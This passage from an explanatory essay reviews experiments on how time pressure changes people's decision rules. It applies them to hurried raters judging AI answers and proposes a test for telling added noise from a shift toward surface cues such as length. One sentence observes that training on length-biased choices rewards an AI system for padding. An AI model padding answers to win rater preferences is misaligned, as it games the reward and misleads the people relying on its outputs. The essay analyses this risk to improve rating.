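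The index fell more when the probabilities were very unequal (from −0.32 to −0.43) than when they were nearly equal (from −0.11 to −0.13). The simulations would predict this pattern, but the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant.

The probabilities had about four times as large an effect as the deadline. In the first experiment, the index fell from −0.12 for sets with nearly equal probabilities to about −0.37 for sets with very unequal ones. In the second, it fell from 0.12 to −0.13. People in both groups therefore searched more by attribute when one outcome dominated, whether or not they were in a hurry. The effect of the deadline appeared in only one group.

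Overall, relative accuracy in the first experiment fell from 0.62 without a time limit to 0.48 with a 15-second limit, but by the second half hurried choices were as good as unhurried ones. The same happened with a 25-second limit. Each half contained about ten hurried problems, so people adapted quickly, even though they saw no gamble played until the end. This is encouraging for raters who work under the same limit for weeks, though a grid of payoffs is much easier to get used to than a stream of unrelated questions.

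Payne and colleagues also checked whether people who searched in the recommended way chose better. In the second half of the first experiment, searching by option was correlated with higher accuracy in three of the four conditions (0.30 to 0.41). In the fourth, which had a deadline and very unequal probabilities, searching by attribute was correlated with better choices. This was also the condition where attribute-by-attribute rules did best in the simulation. But the correlation was only −0.20 (p = 0.08), and in the second experiment all the correlations were positive.

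### Do people speed up first?

Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter information if that is not enough, and change their rule only when the pressure is severe. The 25-second group sped up without changing the order of search, and the 15-second group sped up and changed the order.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on comparing two small groups that already differed. Without a time limit, the index was −0.22 in one group and 0.00 in the other on the same kind of problem, a gap more than three times the size of the shift that the deadline produced. The evidence for putting filtration second is weaker still. The share of time spent on the most likely outcome rose by about three percentage points under the 15-second limit and two under the 25-second limit. The first increase was statistically significant and the second fell just short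 (p = 0.067), but that difference in significance is a poor reason to think that the groups behaved differently.

The number of boxes opened doesn't fit the proposed order very well either. With 25 seconds, people opened 38% fewer boxes (23 instead of 37) but spent only 14% less time on each. So even under the milder limit, they saved more time by opening fewer boxes than by speeding up. Payne and colleagues counted this as filtration only when people concentrated on the important information, and by that standard there was little of it. But the grid had 20 boxes, so at least 17 of the 37 openings were repeats, and 23 openings were still enough to see every figure once. Perhaps people first give up rechecking figures. With 15 seconds, they could no longer see every figure even once, and only then would they have had to decide which to leave out.

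For raters, this would mean that a mild time limit mainly cuts out the second reading, when a person goes back to a claim in one answer after seeing the other answer contradict it. The experiments can't measure how much that matters, because a payoff of $7.76 is the same on a second look.

There is also evidence that people respond to deadlines in different ways. John Maule and colleagues gave people scenarios with a safe and a risky course of action, and set a deadline for half of the participants. *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000) reports that the hurried half felt more anxious and more energetic, and coped in several ways, depending on the task. Maule and Summers add that filtration and acceleration were negatively correlated in that study, and that Maule's group concluded that people tend to adopt one or the other.

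This counts against a fixed order, though less than it may seem to, because a fixed order could also produce a negative correlation. If everyone speeds up first and filters only as a last resort, people who can't speed up much will filter more than those who can. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test the same people under several time limits, from mild to severe, and see what each of them does first.

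Some people respond to time pressure by missing the deadline. Maule and Summers describe a 1990 experiment in which more answers came late as the time limit got tighter, and all the late answers came from a subgroup of participants. If a rating platform discards late answers, it therefore loses the judgments of particular people instead of a random sample. Maule and Summers also asked 220 experienced managers how they had coped with a recent decision made under time pressure, and identified six ways of adapting. Because these are recollections, they are better evidence of what people think they do than of the order in which they do it.

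### Paying for each second

In *When time is money*, Payne, Bettman and Luce imposed a cost on delay instead of setting a deadline. In a simulation, the lexicographic rule was very attractive under this opportunity-cost time pressure. They then ran two experiments to see whether people adapt, varying the cost of delay, how unequal the probabilities were, how the outcomes were correlated, and whether the goal was accuracy or saving effort.

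People generally adapted well, but they had trouble when two features of the problem called for opposite responses, such as when delay was costly and they were told to be accurate. When delay was costly, people aiming for accuracy earned less, in expected value, than people aiming to save effort.

The gambles in the table above show how this can happen. Suppose every second of delay costs 2% of the payoff. Someone who takes 20 seconds to find gamble 1, the better gamble, keeps 60% of $7.67, or $4.60. Someone who settles for gamble 4 after 10 seconds ends up with more, because they keep 80% of $6.93, or $5.54.

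Each student in the experiment gained by being accurate and lost by being slow. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison also lose by being slow but gain nothing by being accurate, so they have even more reason than the students to disregard an instruction to be careful.

### When some information is quicker to see

Every figure in Mouselab is equally quick to read, so evidence on whether hurried people go for what is quickest to see must come from other studies. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a study in which search engine users with a time limit opened fewer documents and spent more time on the results page. They also cite a study of 34 general practitioners in Greece, who asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly when short of time.

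A results page is quick to scan, but someone who can open only one or two documents also has good reason to look there. So these findings don't show that people preferred what was quick to see over what was important. To show that, a researcher has to vary a surface feature while keeping the content the same.

Experiments on framing have recorded which information people use under a deadline. Framing means describing the same outcome in different words, usually as a gain or as a loss. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eye movements while they chose between a certain amount and a gamble. For example, a person starts with 60 yuan and can gamble, with a 25% chance of keeping all of it and a 75% chance of losing it. The screen describes the certain option as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", and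 both leave the person with 15 yuan. People tend to take the certain option when they read "keep" and to gamble when they read "lose".

In the first of two experiments by Gong and colleagues, the analysis included 26 students, who chose either within one second or with no time limit. Under time pressure, they looked at fewer places on the screen and for less time, and the wording had a stronger effect on their choices. Gong and colleagues attribute this to hurried people responding to the gist of an option, such as "a certain loss", without working out the amounts.

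Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing a surface cue, since people can see "keep" or "lose" without doing any arithmetic. Two features of the design make it hard to apply to raters. The one-second deadline is barely long enough to read the options. The certain amount also always equalled the expected value of the gamble, so people lost nothing on average by going with the wording. A rater who goes by confident tone when one of the answers is wrong does lose something, and so might resist the cue more.

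Other research on framing under time pressure has had mixed results. Maule and Summers cite a 1993 experiment in which time pressure reduced the framing effect, and Gong and colleagues mention several more that found a smaller effect or hardly any. One possible reason is that reading the wording also takes time. The wording can't influence people if the limit is so short that they miss it, while a slightly longer limit may let them take in the wording but not the arithmetic. The influence of a surface cue could then rise and then fall as the limit gets shorter. Length and formatting would probably keep their influence at shorter limits than tone would, because people can see them without reading.

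The order of the options also mattered in the second experiment. When people were in a hurry and the certain option was worded as a loss, they gambled more if the gamble came before the certain option. Perhaps a loss they had just read about was especially unpleasant. But they may instead have favoured whichever option came first, as the simulations suggest hurried raters might.

### What the search leaves open

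A record of what people looked at does not show how they used it. Someone who opened every box, option by option, may have multiplied each payoff by its probability, added the payoffs without weighting them, or remembered only the payoff in the 86% column, and the search index would be the same in all three cases.

The index can also change when the rule stays the same. Suppose a person always starts by comparing four gambles on the likeliest outcome, then reads the other three payoffs of the two best gambles, one gamble at a time. A person who finishes makes three moves within an attribute and four within an option, so the index is 0.14. If a deadline stops the same person after seven payoffs, they have made only two of the moves within an option, and the index is −0.20. This fall is more than five times as large as the one in the 15-second experiment, even though the person followed the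 same procedure as far as time allowed. Some or all of the observed shift could have arisen this way.

The same experiment hints that people can change how they decide without changing how they search. Between the first and second half, the relative accuracy of hurried choices rose from 0.33 to 0.63. But people opened about 17 boxes in both halves, the index stayed between −0.27 and −0.29, and the share of time on the likeliest outcome rose only from 40% to 42%. These averages do not show most of what the students learned. They may have become better at remembering or combining the figures, or stopped choosing at random when the beep sounded before they were ready.

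Search records are more useful for ruling explanations out, because nobody can use a figure they have not seen. Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang (2018) used this in *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*. Their participants played 29 games in which two players choose simultaneously and a table shows what each earns for every combination of choices. The most demanding approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. This requires knowing both players' payoffs.

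As the time limit got tighter, people more often ignored the other player's payoffs altogether. Nobody can work out an equilibrium without those payoffs, so these people weren't doing so, whatever they chose. Spiliopoulos and colleagues broke each decision rule into elementary operations, ranked the rules by the number of operations, and estimated statistically how often people used each one. Under time pressure, people moved towards the simpler rules. One rule that became more common was Level 1, in which a player assumes that the other chooses at random and picks the best response. This means adding up one's own payoffs for each choice and taking the highest total, which is the equal-weight rule.

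This is stronger evidence for a strategy shift than the small change in the Mouselab index, since it concerns which information people left out and which rules they used. It also shows that the simpler rule need not be lexicographic, since the equal-weight rule is compensatory. Aiming for the outcome that is best for both players together also became more common, and that rule requires looking at the other player's payoffs. So some people simplified by ignoring half of the table, while others used the whole table but stopped predicting what the other player would do. The shift to simpler rules did not lead to significantly lower earnings.

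## Experiments that fit decision rules to hurried choices

A researcher can give people pairs of options on which the decision rules disagree, then find the rule that best predicts each person's choices. This can help to show how people combined the information they looked at.

### Pairs on which the rules disagree

Answers A and B from the opening section separate the weighted additive rule, which picks A, from the lexicographic rule, which picks B. But the equal-weight rule also picks A, so another pair is needed to distinguish it from the weighted additive rule. Suppose answer E scores 9 for correctness, 4 for completeness and 4 for clarity, while answer F scores 5, 7 and 7. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted additive rule picks E by 6.5 to 6.0, while the equal-weight rule picks F by 19 to 17.

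| | Weighted additive | Equal-weight | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B |
| E or F | E | F | E |

Each rule predicts a pattern of choices, but people slip, so researchers usually add an error rate to each rule and calculate how probable the person's choices would be under it. Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs on which the lexicographic and weighted additive rules disagree, and sides with the lexicographic rule 30 times. Someone who follows that rule and slips a quarter of the time would make exactly these choices with probability 0.75³⁰ × 0.25¹⁰. A follower of the weighted additive rule would have to slip on 30 of the 40 pairs. If error rates can't exceed one half, that rule fits best at one half, where the choices are coin tosses and their probability is 0.5⁴⁰. The first probability is about 190 times as large, so the researcher classifies the rater as lexicographic.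 If some rules have more adjustable numbers than others, researchers also subtract a penalty from a rule's score for each one, since a more flexible rule fits almost any data better.

The classification does not show that a rater used the same rule on every pair. A rater who used the lexicographic rule on 30 pairs and the weighted additive rule on the other 10, without error, would get the same label. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, stresses that a good fit only allows an interpretation of someone's behaviour, and that a model without any rules might fit better.

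Rieskamp also shows that people can change rules within one session, which a single label for the whole session would miss. In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, 24 people guessed which of two shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for a correct answer and paid 1 penny for each of six cues they looked up. Anyone who bought all six would keep at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Yet Rieskamp estimates that people began with a slight preference for the weighted additive rule (0.59, against 0.41 for take-the-best) and moved to take-the-best only as they gained experience.

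Choices alone sometimes barely distinguish the rules. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, compared five models, each of which matched more than 80% of people's choices on average. They therefore also used decision times and people's confidence, because the models make different predictions about which problems should feel hard.

### The lexicographic rule under high time pressure

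The clearest evidence for a strategy shift comes from Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage. In 1999 they reported that people who made inferences under time pressure looked up less information and searched more by attribute, much as Payne and colleagues had found for gambles. *Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) reports three experiments that tested which rule best predicted the inferences themselves. People looked up information on a computerised board before each inference. In one experiment, being slow cost them money, and a lexicographic rule predicted their inferences best. The other two compared high and low time pressure, with high pressure created through either the cost of delay or a time limit on each choice. The lexicographic rule fitted best under both kinds of high pressure, while a weighted linear rule that uses all the available information fitted best under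 low pressure.

So people simplified even when they had no deadline and taking longer only lost them money. But filtration that leaves only the most valid cue looks the same as the lexicographic rule. To find out whether hurried people also stop weighing information, researchers have to show them all of it.

### When the simpler rule takes longer

Take-the-best uses less information than tallying, so one would expect it to be faster. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) tested this in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* by telling people which rule to use. In their first experiment, 206 people recruited online saw pairs of fictional developing countries and chose the one they thought would have the higher gross domestic product next year. For each of seven economic statistics, the screen showed a tick for the country that did better, a red cross for the one that did worse, or an equals sign for a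 tie. The researchers told 107 people to count the ticks (tallying) and 99 to go by the most important statistic on which the countries differed (take-the-best).

The two rules disagreed on all 72 pairs. In one pair, country B had four ticks and country A had only one, but A's tick was for the third most important statistic, which B lacked, and neither country had a tick for the top two. Tallying picks B and take-the-best picks A. People practised with feedback and a ranked list of the statistics. They then judged the same pairs without the list, once at their own pace and once with 2 seconds per pair.

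With 2 seconds to choose, the tallying group, who counted ticks, followed their rule as well as before, but the take-the-best group often failed to follow theirs. Only a version of take-the-best that used the single most important statistic predicted their choices significantly better than chance. Without a time limit, take-the-best users were also slower than the tallying group. The researchers excluded 26 of the 99 people in the take-the-best group for making too many mistakes during practice or missing too many deadlines, but only one person in the tallying group.

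The display explains this result. The statistics appeared in a new order on every trial, so people using take-the-best had to search seven rows for the most important one, and then perhaps for the next. People who were tallying could see at a glance which column had more ticks. In a second experiment, with 194 people, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love always listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the coloured symbols with words such as "better" and "worse". Tallying was now slower than take-the-best, and the 2-second limit impaired it more.

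Counts of elementary operations don't capture either effect, because they treat reading seven ticks as seven steps. People had to use the rule they were given, so the experiments show what people can carry out in 2 seconds but not what they would choose to do. If people pick whichever rule is easiest in the time they have, the screen layout may determine which rule they pick. An AI answer is more like the shuffled display, since its errors can be anywhere in the text.

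### Weighing everything in two seconds

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, challenged the idea that weighing all the information is slow. They suspected that people in earlier experiments had used simple rules because Mouselab made them open one box at a time, though they could have handled more. In one experiment they showed all the information openly, in another they used standard Mouselab with various time limits, and in a third they made the problems more complex. When nothing restricted the search, people quickly made the choices that the weighted additive rule predicts, taking about 1.5 seconds according to a later account.

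To explain this, Glöckner and Betsch proposed a parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network in which each cue raises the activation of the option it favours and lowers that of the other, while the options in turn strengthen the cues that support them. Activation circulates until the network settles on one option. All the cues act at the same time, so an extra cue need not take extra time. Glöckner and Betsch later found that additional information can even speed people up if it agrees with the rest, which is hard to explain if people process one item after another.

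Marius Usher's group in Tel Aviv extended the result from simple plus and minus signs to numbers. In 2018, Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher asked people to choose quickly between two job candidates with scores on three to five attributes, such as intelligence and creativity, and told them how much each attribute counted. The researchers classified 59% of the participants as using the weighted additive rule and 29% as using take-the-best, according to *Weighting or besting*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study. People took less than 2 seconds on average and chose the better candidate about 85% of the time.

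Response times supported the classifications. People classified as weighing every attribute slowed down when the two candidates' totals were close, and people classified as using take-the-best slowed down when the candidates tied on the most important attribute. The method did not use response times to classify people, so they are an independent test of it.

### One attribute at random

A person who uses only one attribute per choice can seem to weigh them all. For example, a rater might judge each pair on a single attribute picked at random, using correctness half of the time, completeness 30% of the time and clarity 20%. Over many pairs, each attribute would influence the choices roughly in proportion to its weight, as it would for someone using the weighted additive rule with some noise. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic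 strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, tested whether this strategy could explain the apparent weighing in fast choices.

In their simulations, the random rule finds the better option only 73% of the time with three attributes and 67% with five, which is below what most people achieve. The researchers therefore added a threshold, so that the person draws another attribute if the options differ too little on the first. With a threshold of three points, the rule is right 83% of the time with three attributes. On answers A and B, it would always skip correctness, where the gap is only two points, and pick A on completeness or clarity, the same choice the weighted additive rule makes.

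When two decision rules produce nearly the same choices, researchers can hardly tell them apart from choices alone, but they can from response times. The table shows two pairs of candidates, with attribute weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| | Weight 3 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, candidate A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Pair 1, candidate B | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Pair 2, candidate A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.67 |
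| Pair 2, candidate B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.33 |

In both pairs A leads by a third of a point, so someone who weighs all three attributes should find the pairs equally hard. Someone who looks at only one attribute should find pair 1 easier, because the candidates differ by at least four points on every attribute there and by at most two in pair 2. If people use the random rule, they should therefore respond faster to pairs with large, opposing differences.

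Atun and colleagues had 54 people in Paris make 450 choices each, with a limit of 3, 4 or 5 seconds for problems with three, four or five attributes, respectively. People chose the better candidate 84% of the time, and the median response took 1.5 seconds. Response times did not depend on how far apart the candidates were on single attributes. Simulations of the random rule with three attributes gave a correlation of −0.18 between the two, but the correlation was 0.05 among the people whose accuracy was low enough that they could have been using the rule. Their response times did depend on the weighted difference between the candidates. A second experiment with 63 people in another country also found no sign of the random rule.

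This is good evidence that some people weigh several numbers in a second or two, but it is less clear how many do. On trials where weighted averaging and take-the-best disagreed, the researchers counted a person as weighing if they sided with the weighted average more than half the time. By this standard, 69% of the Paris group weighed with three attributes and 63% with five. But the average person sided with the weighted average on only 62% and 56% of these trials, so many must have been close to the 50% cutoff. In the second experiment, only 51% of people weighed with three attributes and 40% with four. This group also responded faster, in about 1.1 seconds, which would be consistent with a shift to a simpler rule, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

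Even people classified as using take-the-best did not entirely ignore the other attributes. They were slower and less confident when those attributes conflicted with the most important one, and the size of the difference between the options on that attribute did not fully explain this. They also saved no noticeable time, since their median response times were within a tenth of a second of the other group's. This also counts against the idea that everyone checks attributes in order of importance until the evidence passes a threshold, which hurried people set lower. If that were so, people who stop after one attribute should be faster.

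These two experiments don't show that time pressure leaves the decision rule unchanged, because everyone in them had to choose quickly. The time limits in Paris were also mild, and people missed them on about 1% of trials.

Forst and Glöckner compared faster with slower decisions by asking 67 people to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and 61 to take their time and reflect. Everyone judged 60 pairs of shares from four experts' predictions, and they could see all the predictions and each expert's past accuracy. The fast group took 5.6 seconds per pair and made the rational choice 87% of the time, while the slow group took 9.2 seconds and made it 91% of the time. The mix of decision rules did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, 59% of people best fitted the parallel network, 28% a weighted additive rule, and 13% the equal-weight rule or take-the-best.

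So people who hurried a little lost some accuracy without clearly changing how they decided. But 5.6 seconds is a long time to take in eight plus and minus signs. Only about 17 people used the simpler rules, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest shift.

### Hidden and open displays

The way the figures were displayed partly explains why these findings differ. When people have to uncover each figure, the weighted additive rule requires them to look at every one, and a short time limit rules that out. When six or eight figures are in view, people may take in most of them at once. Rieskamp and Hoffrage used an information board and found a shift to the lexicographic rule, while Glöckner and Betsch put everything in view and found that people weighed the information quickly. If this explanation is right, a deadline makes people simplify mainly when gathering information takes time.

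According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Heuristic Mind*, Thorsten Pachur found that even with every attribute visible, more people used a simple rule when problems had eight attributes than when they had four. Those who still tried to combine all eight made many errors. Pachur (2022) suggests that a small number of symbols favours weighing because people can recognise up to about four similar items without counting them. This does not explain how people average numbers, so Atun and colleagues speculate that people use a separate ability to sense the average of a set.

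Whether people know the weights also matters. The people who chose between job candidates had both the scores and the weights in front of them. In 2007, Bergert and Nosofsky instead had people learn from feedback to judge how poisonous insects were by features such as legs and antennae. Their choices and response times fitted a rule much like the random one, with most people relying on a single feature. Atun and colleagues point out that take-the-best and weighing agreed on every training example, so people who learned to use one good feature never found out that it could mislead them. Pictures of insects also have to be inspected part by part, which is harder than comparing numbers in a table.

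Someone comparing two AI answers can see their length and formatting at once, as in an open display, but checking whether they are correct takes time, like opening boxes in a hidden one. If people combine what they can see at once and leave out what takes time to uncover, a hurried rater should miss more information about quality than about length and formatting. None of these experiments mixed the two kinds of information, so this is only a prediction.

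### More noise instead of a new rule

Hurried people may also choose differently because they make more mistakes. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, tried to separate these mistakes from a change of preference and from a shift in strategy. In their first experiment, 43 people chose one gamble from each of the same 120 pairs in two blocks, with 30 seconds per choice in one block and 2 seconds in the other. The gambles appeared as pie charts with all the amounts visible. The 2-second limit was severe, since people in a pretest had needed 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain amounts was larger.

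People chose the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the long time limit and 40% with the short one. Hurry may have made them bolder, or it may have led them to make more random mistakes, which would also move the rate towards 50%. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used pairs in which the riskier gamble ranged from much worse to much better than the safer one. If hurry made people bolder, they should choose the riskier gamble more often across the whole range. If it led to more random mistakes, they should choose the riskier gamble more often when it is a bad deal and less often when it is a good one.

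Olschewski and Rieskamp wrote the value of a gamble as

*U* = expected value + *β* × standard deviation

where a negative *β* means that the person dislikes risk. The probability of choosing the riskier gamble is then

P(riskier) = Φ((*U*_riskier − *U*_safer) / *θ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large difference into nearly 0% or 100%. A larger *θ* means noisier choices. Under the 2-second limit, *θ* rose from 0.15 to 0.32, while *β* barely changed. An option that leads by 0.2 would be chosen 91% of the time at the lower noise level and 73% at the higher one. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other assumptions about how errors arise and reached the same conclusion.

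Their second experiment, with 60 people, set each person's time limit, about 4 seconds on average, based on their speed during practice. Again, *θ* rose, from 0.26 to 0.36, and *β* did not change. In some pairs, one gamble was worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3% of the time with the long limit and 10% under time pressure. When it was the safer one, the rate rose from 17% to 22%. A shift toward or away from risk cannot explain why both mistakes became more common.

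The researchers also estimated how many people used a simple rule that compares the gambles one payoff at a time. The share rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second. The second rise narrowly failed their statistical test, but it is almost as large as the first, so it would be odd to accept only the first. The most common simple rule started with the lowest payoff of each gamble. Most people kept weighing up the gambles, but less reliably, while a minority seem to have switched to a simple rule.

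This complicates the explanation based on displays, because some people apparently simplified even though all the information was in view. Perhaps 2 seconds is too short even for an open display. Some of the rise could also come from the analysis, which assumed that people using a simple rule had the same chance of error on every pair, while the errors of people who weighed depended on how close the two gambles were. Someone who kept weighing but sometimes pressed a key at random might therefore have been classified as using a simple rule.

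Seitz, Rieskamp and Jarecki (2023), in *Time pressure affects response precision but not psychological similarity*, looked for simplification in other tasks and did not find it. In one experiment, 61 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted new ones, half of them with an average of 0.9 seconds per object. Hurried people were less consistent, but there was no credible evidence that they attended to fewer features, or that they merely counted the features on which objects differed, ignoring by how much.

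In the other experiment, 175 people rated how similar two objects were, first without a time limit and then with limits averaging 2.0, 1.2 or 0.5 seconds. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 0.13 with no limit to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.18. But the average ratings put the pairs in the same order under every limit. If people had started to ignore some features, pairs that differed mainly on those features should have ranked as more similar. A small change in the weight people gave each feature could have left the order intact, so the result is stronger evidence against a large shift than against a small one. Judging similarity is also a different task from choosing, and nobody had to trade a good feature against a bad one.

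### A test that tells noise from a shift

The same reasoning gives a test for choices between AI answers. Let *q* be how much better A is than B in quality, and *s* how much better it looks on the surface, for example because of its formatting. Suppose that without a time limit

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2*q* + *s*))

so that a unit of quality counts twice as much as a unit of surface appeal. If A is one unit better in quality and one unit worse on the surface, the exponent contains 2 − 1 = 1, and A wins 73% of the time.

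If time pressure only adds noise, both coefficients shrink by the same factor. If they halve, to 1 and 0.5, A wins 62% of the time. If raters instead begin to judge mostly by the surface, and the coefficients become 0.5 and 1, A wins only 38% of the time. Equal shrinkage can bring A's share closer to 50% but never below it, so a reversal is strong evidence of a shift in how raters judge.

The absence of a reversal doesn't rule out a drop in the weight of quality relative to the surface. If the coefficient for quality falls from 2 to 1.5 and the one for the surface stays at 1, A wins 62% of the time, the same as with pure noise. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher needs a second kind of pair, in which A is better in both respects.

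| Coefficients for quality and surface | A better in quality, worse on the surface | A better in both |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit: 2 and 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Noise only: 1 and 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| Quality counts less: 1.5 and 1 | 62% | 92% |
| Surface dominates: 0.5 and 1 | 38% | 82% |

Neither column is enough by itself. The left one cannot separate noise from a mild shift, and the right one cannot separate noise from a large shift. Together they determine both coefficients. Let *L* be the log-odds of choosing A, that is, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is A's share. Then

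quality coefficient = (*L*_both + *L*_conflict) / 2

surface coefficient = (*L*_both − *L*_conflict) / 2

Without a time limit, *L* is 3 for pairs where A is better in both respects and 1 for pairs where quality and surface conflict. These values recover the coefficients, 2 for quality and 1 for surface. The researcher then checks whether their ratio changes under time pressure. If it stays at 2, the time limit has only added noise.

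The type of noise also matters. Suppose hurried raters judge two thirds of the pairs as before and guess on the rest. A's share falls to 65% in conflicting pairs and 80% in the others, and the formulas give coefficients of about 1.02 and 0.38. Their ratio rises from 2 to 2.7, as if the raters cared less about the surface, although they have only started guessing. It was therefore useful that Olschewski and Rieskamp tried several assumptions about errors.

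A fall in the ratio does not show that raters care less about quality, either. Someone without time to check the facts gets only a rough impression of which answer is better but can still see the formatting clearly, so their choices will depend less on true quality even if they value it as much as before. The test measures how strongly each attribute influences the choices, and a reward model is trained on those choices.

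Adding raters averages out noise, but it averages out shifts only if they go in different directions. If each rater independently has a 62% chance of choosing A, a majority of 101 raters will choose A about 99 times out of 100. If the chance is 38%, the majority will choose A less than once in 100 times. If some raters shift to coefficients of 0.5 and 1 while the others become noisier, B overtakes A once more than half have shifted. In the experiments by Olschewski and Rieskamp, the share of people using simple rules rose by less than 20 percentage points. If a fifth of the raters shifted, A would still get 57% of the choices in this example, but B could win pairs whose answers are closer in quality.

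## Experiments on hurried readers of text

In most of the experiments so far, people chose from tables in which every figure took about equally long to read. A reader of prose can see at a glance which of two texts is longer, but may need minutes to find out which is correct. Hurried readers may therefore start with whatever they can judge fastest, instead of following the lexicographic rule and starting with whatever matters most.

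### Importance and reading cost

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that checking two answers for correctness takes 120 seconds and identifies the better one 90% of the time, while comparing their length takes one second and is right 60% of the time. A reader with three minutes should check correctness, but one with 30 seconds can't finish the check and does better by choosing the longer answer than by guessing, which would be right half the time.

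This assumes that an unfinished check is worth little. A reader may have to read most of both answers before noticing that they contradict each other. In that case, the reader learns almost nothing about which is correct in the first 30 seconds of checking, and length is the best cue available. If accuracy instead rose steadily with time, a reader who finished a quarter of the check would already pick the better answer 60% of the time, and could do just as well by checking correctness until time ran out as by using length.

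The two orders differ a lot here. Judging by length takes one second and gains 10 percentage points over guessing. Fully checking correctness takes 120 seconds and gains 40 points, or a third of a point per second. Correctness is much more informative than length, but judging by length gains 30 times as much per second.

Looking at length first does no harm if the reader then does the full check. If the two cues err independently, a reader who combines them sensibly would weight each by the log-odds that it is right. The full check gets a weight of 2.2 and length gets 0.4, so the reader follows the check whenever the two disagree. If hurry lowers the check's accuracy to 55%, its weight falls to 0.2, and the reader should go by length instead.

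Choosing the longer answer more often doesn't prove that a reader went by length. In this example, the longer answer is more often the better one, so a reader who always completes the check picks the longer answer 58% of the time, if the check works equally well whichever answer is longer.

Choosing the longer answer also stops working when writers pad their answers. For example, the better answer might be longer in 60 of 100 pairs. If writers pad the worse answer in 30 of those 60 until it is the longer one, readers who choose by length pick the better answer only 30 times, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. Readers can't notice this unless they check some of the pairs, and padding makes checking slower. Training an AI system on such choices rewards it for padding.

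### Are cues persuasive because they are quick to read?

Psychologists who study persuasion have worked on a similar question since the late 1970s. Shelly Chaiken distinguishes systematic processing, in which people weigh the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they follow a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". She lists the length of a message and the number of arguments in it among the cues for such rules. In her theory and a similar one by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people rely more on cues when they lack the motivation or the ability to examine the arguments, and a reader who is short of time lacks the ability.

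Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, objected that the classic experiments had varied the kind of information together with how easy it was to take in. They went through 13 of the best-known studies and judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in every one. For example, the cue might be a short statement about the speaker's expertise, followed by a five-minute recording of the arguments. The cue came before the arguments in nine of the studies and at the same time in the other four. People who didn't care much about the issue may have followed the cue simply because it was short and they reached it early.

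To test this, they used a long cue, a one-page résumé. Students at the University of Maryland read about a plan to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam, then a man's résumé, and then his letter with six arguments for the exam. The résumé presented him as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education. Half of the students believed that the exam might be introduced at their own university, and the other half believed that it concerned colleges far away.

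Students who might have to take the exam rated the plan at 0.22 on a scale from −4 to 4 if the expert had written the letter, and at −0.95 if the non-expert had. Among students who would not be affected, the writer's expertise made no reliable difference (−0.54 and −0.01). This reverses the usual finding that expertise mainly sways people who don't care about the issue. The credentials ran to a page, and apparently only the motivated students took them in.

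This single experiment had about 100 people and found a modest effect, and it varied motivation, not time. Still, it supports the idea that the effort of reading something matters more than whether it counts as a "cue" or an "argument".

### Length as a sign of strength

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, varied the length of a message while keeping its content nearly the same. In their study, 120 students read an interview in which a biology student argued against protecting the environment. He made three arguments, either strong or weak. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80, and people in a pretest found the long and short versions equally strong. One or two weeks earlier, the students had listed what they knew about the issue and what they had done about it, and the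 researchers divided them into three groups by how much they had listed.

The students recorded their opinions on a 15-point scale, with higher numbers meaning less support for protecting the environment. Before reading, the average was 2.2. Among the students who had listed least, the average was about 5.4 after the long version and 3.9 after the short one. Among those who had listed most, it was about 3.5 and 3.4. So length persuaded the readers who knew little about the issue, as one would expect if they relied on it because they could not assess the text themselves. However, the evidence that the groups differed is weak. The effect of length was significant in the least knowledgeable group and absent in the others, but a direct test of whether it varied with knowledge was not significant.

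The students also rated the arguments themselves, for example on how convincing and how carefully thought out they were. Length made no significant difference to these ratings. Even the students who knew least rated the weak arguments about four points lower than the strong ones, though the weak ones changed their opinions at least as much. They could tell a bad argument from a good one when asked, but did not use this ability when forming an opinion. Raters of AI answers have an advantage here, because their instructions ask about quality directly. But the students thought the speaker more of an expert when he spoke at length, and a similar impression might influence a rater who is asked for an overall preference.

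In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments instead. Wood and colleagues report that people who seemed to be processing heuristically agreed more with a message with nine arguments than one with three. According to *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, the topic was again a final exam, which would start either the next year or in ten years. Students with ten years to go responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. Students who might soon sit the exam agreed more when strong arguments were added and less when weak ones were added.

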